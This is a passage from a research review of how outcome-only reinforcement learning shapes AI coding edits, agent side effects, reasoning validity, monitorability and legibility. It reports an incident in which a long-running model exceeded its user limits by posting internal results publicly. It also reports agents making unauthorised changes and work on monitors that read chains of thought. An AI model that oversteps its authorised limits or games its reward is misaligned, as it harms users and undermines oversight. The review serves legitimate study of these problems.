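The last two rows of the table come from a different test, in which Zhan and colleagues gave the models 1,512 correct programs and asked them to fix each one. The right response was to return the program unchanged, and test-only training made all three models less likely to do that.

Selection can explain this. Every program in the training set had a bug, so attempts that returned the program unchanged always failed and became rarer with training. The model then also edited programs that it should have left alone. Adding correct programs to the training set would reward leaving the code unchanged on some tasks, and the existing tests could score this without a new measure of edit size.

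Training on tests led the models to make more needless changes, but they broke fewer of the correct programs, probably because they had become better at programming. Reviewers still have to read the needless changes to know that they are harmless.

### Why rewriting might spread

If selection drove the growth in edits, large edits should have passed more often than small ones. Zhan and colleagues checked this in two of the untrained models by sampling 16 attempts at each training task. Small edits passed slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.13 in one model and 0.14 in the other. By the Price equation, the first training steps should therefore have made edits a little smaller, so the initial correlation does not explain why edits on the training tasks later doubled in size.

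The share of correct fixes that were small fell in all four of Ke and colleagues' comparisons. Random drift has no preferred direction, so it is unlikely to have caused all four declines. It could explain a single run, such as Zhan and colleagues', in which edits kept growing after the pass rate had levelled off.

A more likely explanation is that the correlation changes during training. To write a small patch, the model has to find the fault, which differs from bug to bug. Rewriting the program from its description works on any bug, so every task can reinforce rewriting. As the model gets better at writing whole programs, this may become the safer way to pass, even if it was riskier at first. Measuring the correlation at intervals during a run would test this.

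The simplest way to test whether a model needs large edits to pass is to ask it for small ones. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) added one clause to a bug-fixing request, asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, unnecessary editing fell by a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra edits had not been helping those models pass.

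Asking a model for minimal changes does not always work. When Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to Verilog programs, its rate of small, correct fixes rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its overall rate of correct fixes fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. *CROCODIL* (2026), a study of models that edit one another's code, found that a strict prompt had no consistent effect on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. It shrank the model's edits to code from three other models and enlarged its edits to code from two more. Damani and colleagues' model had a similar instruction throughout its training and learned to disregard it, since following it earned no reward.

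### Unneeded edits in finished models

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much current commercial models edit. They took 400 short Python functions, about ten lines long on average, and put one or two small faults into each. Because they had introduced the faults themselves, they knew the smallest fix. If *C* is the faulty program, *G* the known fix and *M* the model's fix, the excess is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

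where *d* is the number of token changes needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of zero means that the model changed as much code as the known fix does. The average for fixes that passed was 0.195, so the unneeded changes amounted to about a fifth of the longer program.

One function needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and a resampling step. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among the models whose five attempts at this function all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models did not always make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

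The measure corresponds well to what reviewers care about. Three programmers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing fixes without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority had a preference, the majority found the fix with the smaller excess easier to review in 95% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 97%. A large excess is sometimes justified, however. One reviewer examined 100 passing fixes with a high excess, reached a clear judgment on 96, and judged 18% of those to be valid alternative repairs.

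The same study is one of the few to include a measure related to readability, cognitive complexity, which counts the branches and nested blocks that make code harder to follow. It matched the programmers' choice of the easier fix in 73% of the pairs where the two fixes scored differently, so it is a much rougher guide than edit size. Edit size is also imperfect, because a large rewrite can leave the code clearer than before. None of the training experiments described here measured readability before and after training on tests alone, so they don't show whether such training makes code more or less readable.

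Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a reward for correctness alone, it ended with an average excess of 0.189. With a penalty for excess edits, it ended at 0.050 and passed slightly more often. The reward can therefore control edit size, but this comparison does not show whether the correctness-only reward made edits larger than they were before training.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

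A software project's maintainers judge many qualities of code at once and decide whether it gets used. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

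Maintainers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score from the maintainers was 24.2 percentage points below their score from the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, these gaps imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

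The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality.** The change did not properly resolve the issue, or it had bugs of its own.
- **Damage to other code.** The change broke something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality.** The change was verbose, for instance, or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests might catch the faults that led to the first two kinds of rejection, but SWE-bench does not test code quality at all.

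The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Higher test scores therefore did not always come with worse code. Because these are all finished commercial models, the review does not show whether their developers trained for quality directly.

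The 24-point gap does not show that reinforcement learning made the code worse, because the review did not include the models as they were before that training. An untrained model's passing code might have fared as badly or worse. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but that estimate was significant only at the 10% level and shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

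METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their changes after review. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of comments. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

FrontierCode, a later benchmark published by the coding-agent company Cognition in June 2026, uses acceptance criteria that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped write. It does not repeat METR's comparison. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. These tasks are difficult as well as strictly judged, so a low score can reflect wrong code as much as poor style.

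### Measuring side effects

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for. In a single function, it might be a reordered input list, as in the median example. Zhu and colleagues classified 530 passing repairs with a very large excess, and 35% of them changed what the function returned, what else it affected or whether it modified its inputs. An agent with tools can change much more, including files, databases, calendars, accounts and other people's work. A test that only looks for one new calendar entry will pass even if the agent also deleted the week's other entries.

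The direct way to find such changes is to record the whole state before and after the run, list every difference, and exclude those the user authorised. The remaining differences are side effects. Two earlier benchmarks do part of this. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, checks for unexpected modifications.

Comparing two snapshots misses some events. If an agent deletes a file and then restores it, the snapshots match, although a colleague may have needed the file in between. An email has its effect on the person who reads it, and no snapshot of the sender's computer includes that person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark, SABench, that uses the log of the agent's actions. A program extracts every successful change from the log and replays the changes on the starting state to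 see whether the agent reached the goal. It then computes

side effects = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

that is, the changes *W* that the agent made, minus those that the user authorised and a few routine bookkeeping changes that the task implies.

The 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage that also has an internal ticket. An agent that replies and also comments on the ticket has done more than the user asked. In another, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages match, and any action counts as unauthorised until the agent asks which one the user means.

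Eleven models each attempted every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure overstates how often successful runs have side effects, because much of it comes from the 45 ambiguous tasks, where a run can count as reaching the goal when there was no goal that it could have missed. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

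A model's success rate did not reliably predict how often it caused side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Side effects were about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or had related records in another tool. Half of the runs with side effects included one that people outside the organisation could see.

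Someone still has to decide what the user authorised, and reasonable people differ on that. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, but not on some others. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78. The overall rate drops from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count.

### Side effects in long runs

An agent that works for hours has more chances to do something nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and some of its attempts exceeded limits set by its users or environment. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behavior.

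In one case, the model was told to post its results only inside the company and published them on a public website instead. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but this could not undo its effects because other people had already read it and used the method in their own work.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together do something the user would not have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were low in severity. OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after access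 resumed.

The account is evidence of what such a model can do. OpenAI attributes the incidents to the model's persistence but does not compare versions trained with different rewards, so it is unclear how much of the unwanted behavior came from rewarding only the result.

### Does training on outcomes increase side effects?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that training can worsen properties the checker never scores. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that act for people in the real world, for example by making phone calls. Such an agent should respect business hours and should not keep calling someone who doesn't answer. A reward for the outcome alone cannot express these limits, and Li and Shi point out that breaking them often improves apparent success. An agent that calls ten times will reach more people than one that gives up after two, so training on that reward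 makes repeated calling more common.

SABench results suggest the same trade-off. In a separate test on 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of goals reached also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of that drop is probably because the benchmark does not simulate the rest of the conversation, so an agent that stops to ask leaves the task unfinished. Many training environments have no simulated user either. If nobody answers the agent's questions, asking fails every time, and training will teach the agent to go ahead without asking.

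Direct measurements are scarce. Zhan and colleagues gave their 27-billion-parameter models software projects that had nothing to repair because the developers' fix was already in place. The starting model broke 11.0% of these projects, and the model trained only on tests broke 13.1%. This increase is in the predicted direction but small, and the same training made the model less likely to break correct programs in the single-file test. A stronger experiment would train an office agent only to reach its goals and count its unauthorised changes at intervals during training, on tasks it could complete without them.

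## Does a correct answer come with sound reasoning that explains it?

A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can have two flaws that checking the answer does not detect. Its steps may be invalid, or the model may not have used them to reach the answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. A pupil who remembers the answer and copies out a textbook derivation writes valid steps but did not use them to get the answer. Invalid steps are a problem for people who want to learn from the reasoning or build on it, and unused steps are a problem for people who read it to find out why the model answered as it did.

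### How much of the reward goes to unsound reasoning

Let *v* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, c₁ the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and c₀ the chance that unsound reasoning does. The pass rate is then

p = v·c₁ + (1 − v)·c₀

and the share of rewarded attempts that are unsound is

q = (1 − v)·c₀ / p

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) both split the reward in this way. Suppose 40% of attempts are sound and always right, and the rest are random guesses among four options. The guesses add 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 points, to the pass rate, so 27% of rewarded attempts are unsound. If the guesses are instead among a thousand integers, the unsound share falls to about 0.15%. This is why some developers, including the Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 teams, drop multiple-choice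 questions or rewrite them as open ones.

Real errors beat chance because unsound reasoning is rarely a blind guess. For multiple-choice questions, Guo and colleagues write

c₀ = (1 − λ)·s + λ/n

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* measures how strongly the model prefers the right option despite its flawed reasoning. If the wrong options are implausible, the model can eliminate them without solving the problem, so *s* is high. With λ at one half, *s* at 60% and four options, c₀ is 42.5%, and the unsound share of rewarded attempts rises from 27% to 39%.

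To test the effect of the wrong options, Guo and colleagues trained models on questions cut down to two options and scored them on questions with ten. Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% when each training question kept the wrong option that had misled the model most, and 39.9% when it kept the one that had misled it least. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 53.2% and 49.4%. Guessing alone cannot explain the difference, because a blind guess had a 50% chance of being rewarded in every case. The test measured accuracy, so it only indirectly supports their account of unsound reasoning.

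Flawed reasoning can also reach the right number on open-ended questions more often than chance. Two errors can cancel out, a skipped case can leave the answer unchanged, or a model can extend a pattern from small cases without justifying it. The model may also have memorized the answer from its training data.

The share of rewarded attempts with unsound reasoning also depends on difficulty. If unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time, it accounts for 7% of rewarded attempts when 40% of all attempts are sound, but 49% when only 5% are sound. This share should therefore be highest on the hardest problems.

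### Audits of correct answers

That prediction fits the results of ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and had Claude look for flaws in those with correct answers. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of these. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, using as few weighings as possible. The model gives the correct answer, two weighings, but it starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would not balance in that arrangement, so the model's conclusions about which side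 is heavier are baseless.

This rate is far above what guessing would produce. Unsound reasoning would have reached the right answer about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a guess among a thousand integers. This estimate assumes that sound reasoning always succeeded and that the model was right on about 23% of the problems, its average on Ye and colleagues' test sets.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right. Rewarding only the final answer therefore reinforces the wrong steps in the first group and discourages the right steps in the second.

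### The case that training favours sound reasoning

An audit of an untrained model does not show what training does to the flaws. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that RLVR reduces them. They assume that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer, so c₁ > c₀. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is then

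sound attempts: (1 − v)(c₁ − c₀)/σ

unsound attempts: −v(c₁ − c₀)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the four-option example, these come to about +0.90 and −0.60. A lucky guess gets the same positive advantage as a sound solution, but three guesses in four fail, so guessing loses on average.

This is the selection effect that the Price equation describes, with soundness as the trait. The proof uses nothing specific to logic, and Wen and colleagues use the same argument to explain why responses grow longer during training, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short".

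The theorem concerns the average over all unsound reasoning, so training can still strengthen a particular shortcut while unsound reasoning as a whole declines. This can happen when the shortcut nearly always gives the right answer on one kind of problem, because its own c₀ is then close to 1. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce such biases from a model's earlier training. Training also stops favouring sound reasoning on a question once every attempt at it passes.

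They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, an open recipe for RLVR, and had a language model judge the reasoning. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

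Wen and colleagues' main experiment addresses a dispute about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. Earlier studies had found that untrained models catch up with trained ones when *K* is large, which led some researchers to conclude that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K counts lucky answers. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses at a question have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

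An alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of *K* attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, the published DAPO model scored higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *K* up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, Math-500 and AMC23. On Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers, training brought no improvement.

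The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues collected several verdicts on each solution, combined them by three different rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. A judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 might still prefer the style of reasoning that RLVR produces, and the manual checks were too few to rule this out.

Other evidence from text mathematics mostly agrees with them. After training with GRPO on final answers alone, Ye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had flaws in 8% of its correct test answers, compared with 26.28% in the earlier audit. The two audits may not have used the same problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Discarding training attempts that had the right answer but poorly scored steps reduced the 8% to 6%. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made reasoning on GSM8K, a set of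 school word problems, more locally coherent, particularly on problems the model learned to solve. The paper warns that a solution can still be invalid when each step fits the one before it, for example if it misreads the question.

### Higher accuracy without more reliable answers

Training had a different effect on questions about images. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer.

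| Share of all responses | Before training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Correct answer that the reasoning does not support | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct answer that the reasoning supports | 47.3% | 47.4% |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from answers that did not follow from the reasoning. In one example, the model derives a value of −11 but answers 10, which would earn the full reward if the stored answer were 10. The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning rose to about 51% after 20 to 30 steps but fell back by step 140, so stopping early would have kept that improvement.

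Selection may explain the later decline. When a derivation goes wrong, a model that reports its result always fails, while one that picks a listed option instead sometimes passes. The most common inconsistency on multiple-choice questions was of this kind. The reasoning reached one option, but the final answer named another or chose the nearest value. The share of correct but unsupported answers also rose on open questions, from 0.2% to 3.1%.

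The judge sometimes reported a contradiction where there was none, because it received only text and could not match a letter to its meaning when the options were in a picture. It also misread some responses that revised an early answer. If training made such revisions more common, part of the measured increase would come from these misreadings.

A second run makes it less likely that the judge produced the whole effect. Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, which has no images, and scored it with the same tests and judge. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and inconsistency among all responses fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. In the matching run on image questions, inconsistency ended at 8.2%. The two training sets differ in more than their use of images, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

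Consistency is also a lower standard than validity, because an answer can follow from wrong reasoning. But Jia and colleagues' result concerns a failure that a reader can notice without solving the problem. A reward that ranked correct attempts by the quality of their reasoning raised the share of answers that were both correct and supported to 54.7%.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

If answers are a poor guide to reasoning, a developer might reward the steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps on GSM8K, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They scored accuracy on 1,319 questions and the logical validity of the reasoning on 45 of them.

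| Reward in training | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

The step reward produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The paper's summary states that this reward led to more valid steps, but the paper's own results contradict this. The model trained on the step reward alone wrote about six and a half more steps than the reference solutions contained, and it often contradicted itself. The reward checked whether numbers matched but not whether the logic was sound, so it also had a coverage gap.

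The comparison is too small to rank the rewards. Each result comes from a single training run, and with 45 questions, 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 valid solutions. The untrained model's accuracy also comes from a test where it didn't write out its reasoning.

### From checking answers to grading proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a grader that reads the whole argument. They observed that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and called faulty proofs correct even when the errors were obvious. Many theorems also have no numerical answer to check.

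They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. They then trained a language model to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. If the model predicted *s′* and the mathematician's score was *s*, the model's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

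This reward left the critique unchecked. The grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while describing a flaw that did not exist, just as a model can give a correct answer with invented reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, again on expert judgments, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the scores were no less accurate, but the ratings in that average also came from the second grader.

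The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-critique)

provided that the output has the right format. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it, with a good critique, earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate critique earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair errors before submitting.

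As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues then ran the first grader many times on each proof and used the second to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels completely.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grader. The model also used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each. The scores show that graded proofs can train a strong prover, but not how much of its strength came from the grading, because Shao and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model on final answers.

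Grading proofs makes the reward depend on whether the proof is valid. But a valid proof may not show how the model found the result, so this grading does not establish whether the written reasoning explains the answer.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two further properties of the reasoning. Causal importance is the extent to which the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. With *T* tokens of reasoning in all,

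causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. Suppose that the original answer has a probability of 10% until four fifths of the way through the reasoning, and 90% from then on. The divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.53 bits, so the score is 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.42. If the probability is 90% from the start, the score is zero, and the reasoning changed nothing.

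The score can also be low when part of the reasoning was essential. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the score is only 0.05.

Sufficiency is whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing, so a low score is strong evidence that the text is vague. Scores were almost identical with a different reader model.

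They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises, rewarding only the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

These counts show that better answers do not guarantee more useful reasoning. They do not show a general decline, because they cover slightly less than half of the tasks. On a task that asks for a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's entire reasoning by the end of training was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

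### Training without any reasoning

If the reasoning on such tasks contributed nothing, a model should learn them equally well without it. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training, changing only the instructions so that models answered directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

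The two measures therefore identified the tasks on which reasoning helped. They also explain why rewarding answers fails to preserve reasoning on the other tasks. When the answer does not depend on the text before it, vague text passes the checker as often as detailed text, so selection does not favor detail.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, larger accuracy gains went with larger sufficiency gains (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with causal importance was weak and not statistically significant.

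Training also improved the reasoning on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Neither causal importance nor sufficiency can replace a check of validity, as the paper's sample of the improved reasoning shows. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. A reader can follow the trained model's reasoning to the same answer, but it calculates the area of the wrong shape, a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), as half of 6 × 1.5.

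Results for other models were broadly similar. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version ended with sufficient reasoning on more tasks, although causal importance stayed near zero on some.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which the model scored near zero, they fine-tuned it on explanations that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if for a student. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn a method rather than the solutions. They then trained the model with ordinary RLVR.

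| Number of explanations | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.2 to 0.3 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of explanations. The model could evidently have earned more reward on these tasks by reasoning, but training on answers alone did not lead it to do so. Useful reasoning was probably too rare in its early attempts for selection to reinforce it.

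The second remedy needs no expert examples. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer. Either one generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also scored the text after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains persisted. They repeated the experiment with three more random seeds for causal importance but not for sufficiency, because of the cost of the reader model.

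The added rewards made the reasoning more concrete, but not necessarily valid. One task was to find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the sufficiency reward counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two counts were equal.

### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

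Some studies have found that RLVR makes reasoning more informative about a model's behaviour, at least early in training, although the reward doesn't score this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when this happens. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and had a second model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the response. The score is the share of influenced responses that the monitor identifies correctly, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it identifies correctly.

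They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on different kinds of data. The instruction-following tasks reward a model for obeying stated constraints on its output. The table gives the average change in the monitor's score for both models on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
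|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated by luck, because each is the best result among several checkpoints. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Instruction-following data also helped as a final stage after training on the other data, raising the smaller model's best score from 0.42 to 0.57. By contrast, training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

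Better performance did not reliably come with more informative reasoning. The correlation was positive on some subjects and negative on others, and it differed between the models. Raising the length limit in mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but reduced the average monitoring score from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models rarely solve hard problems, so training has few successes to build consistent reasoning habits from.

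Models that scored higher tended to produce a narrower range of outputs and attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Their answers usually attended less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence. Their main test changes the prompt, so a model might score well by following the prompt closely even if its answer did not depend on its reasoning.

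They therefore ran another test in which they altered the end of the reasoning, for instance by swapping its conclusion, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on one test generally did well on the other. This pattern was less consistent for the smaller model, especially outside mathematics.

These findings are compatible with Yu and colleagues' results. Xiong and colleagues started with models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, while Yu and colleagues started with models that had not. This difference may account for much of the disagreement, since even a few dozen good explanations before RLVR changed the outcome in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Applying the truncation test to Xiong and colleagues' checkpoints would show whether the reasoning that was more informative to a monitor also did more to determine the answer.

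## Does the written reasoning stay readable?

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow its reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the final answer does not score it. A chain of thought can be sound, and the model can rely on it for its answer, even if no person can follow it. Reasoning gets harder to follow when a model mixes languages, skips steps, gives ordinary words private meanings or writes text that means nothing to anyone else. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example of such text, including the line "Ear illusions," that METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

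These changes need separate measurements. A count of foreign words, for instance, cannot detect an English word that has changed its meaning.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, the first version of R1, which was trained with rewards for correct answers and format, without first imitating example solutions. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, particularly English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable solutions. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but the model scored slightly lower on its tasks.

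DeepSeek added this reward to the one for a correct answer, so a wrong attempt entirely in English would earn 1, a right attempt half in English 1.5, and a right attempt entirely in English 2. Part of each update then goes into teaching the model to stay in one language, which could lower accuracy a little even if mixing languages had never helped the reasoning. The lower scores could also mean that mixing did help, for example because one language has a shorter or more exact term.

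Mixing languages is also a mild form of illegibility, since anyone who reads both languages or has a translation program can recover the meaning. Sullivan and Koller doubt that it departs from human language at all, because bilingual people mix languages too.

### What a reward for answers permits

Sullivan and Koller give language drift a mathematical definition. Let *P* be the distribution of reasoning *z* and answers *y* that people would write for a prompt *x*, and let π be the model. Then

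LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

that is, the KL divergence between human and model outputs, averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute *P*, so the definition is a tool for proofs. In this direction, the divergence is large when the model rarely writes things that people often write.

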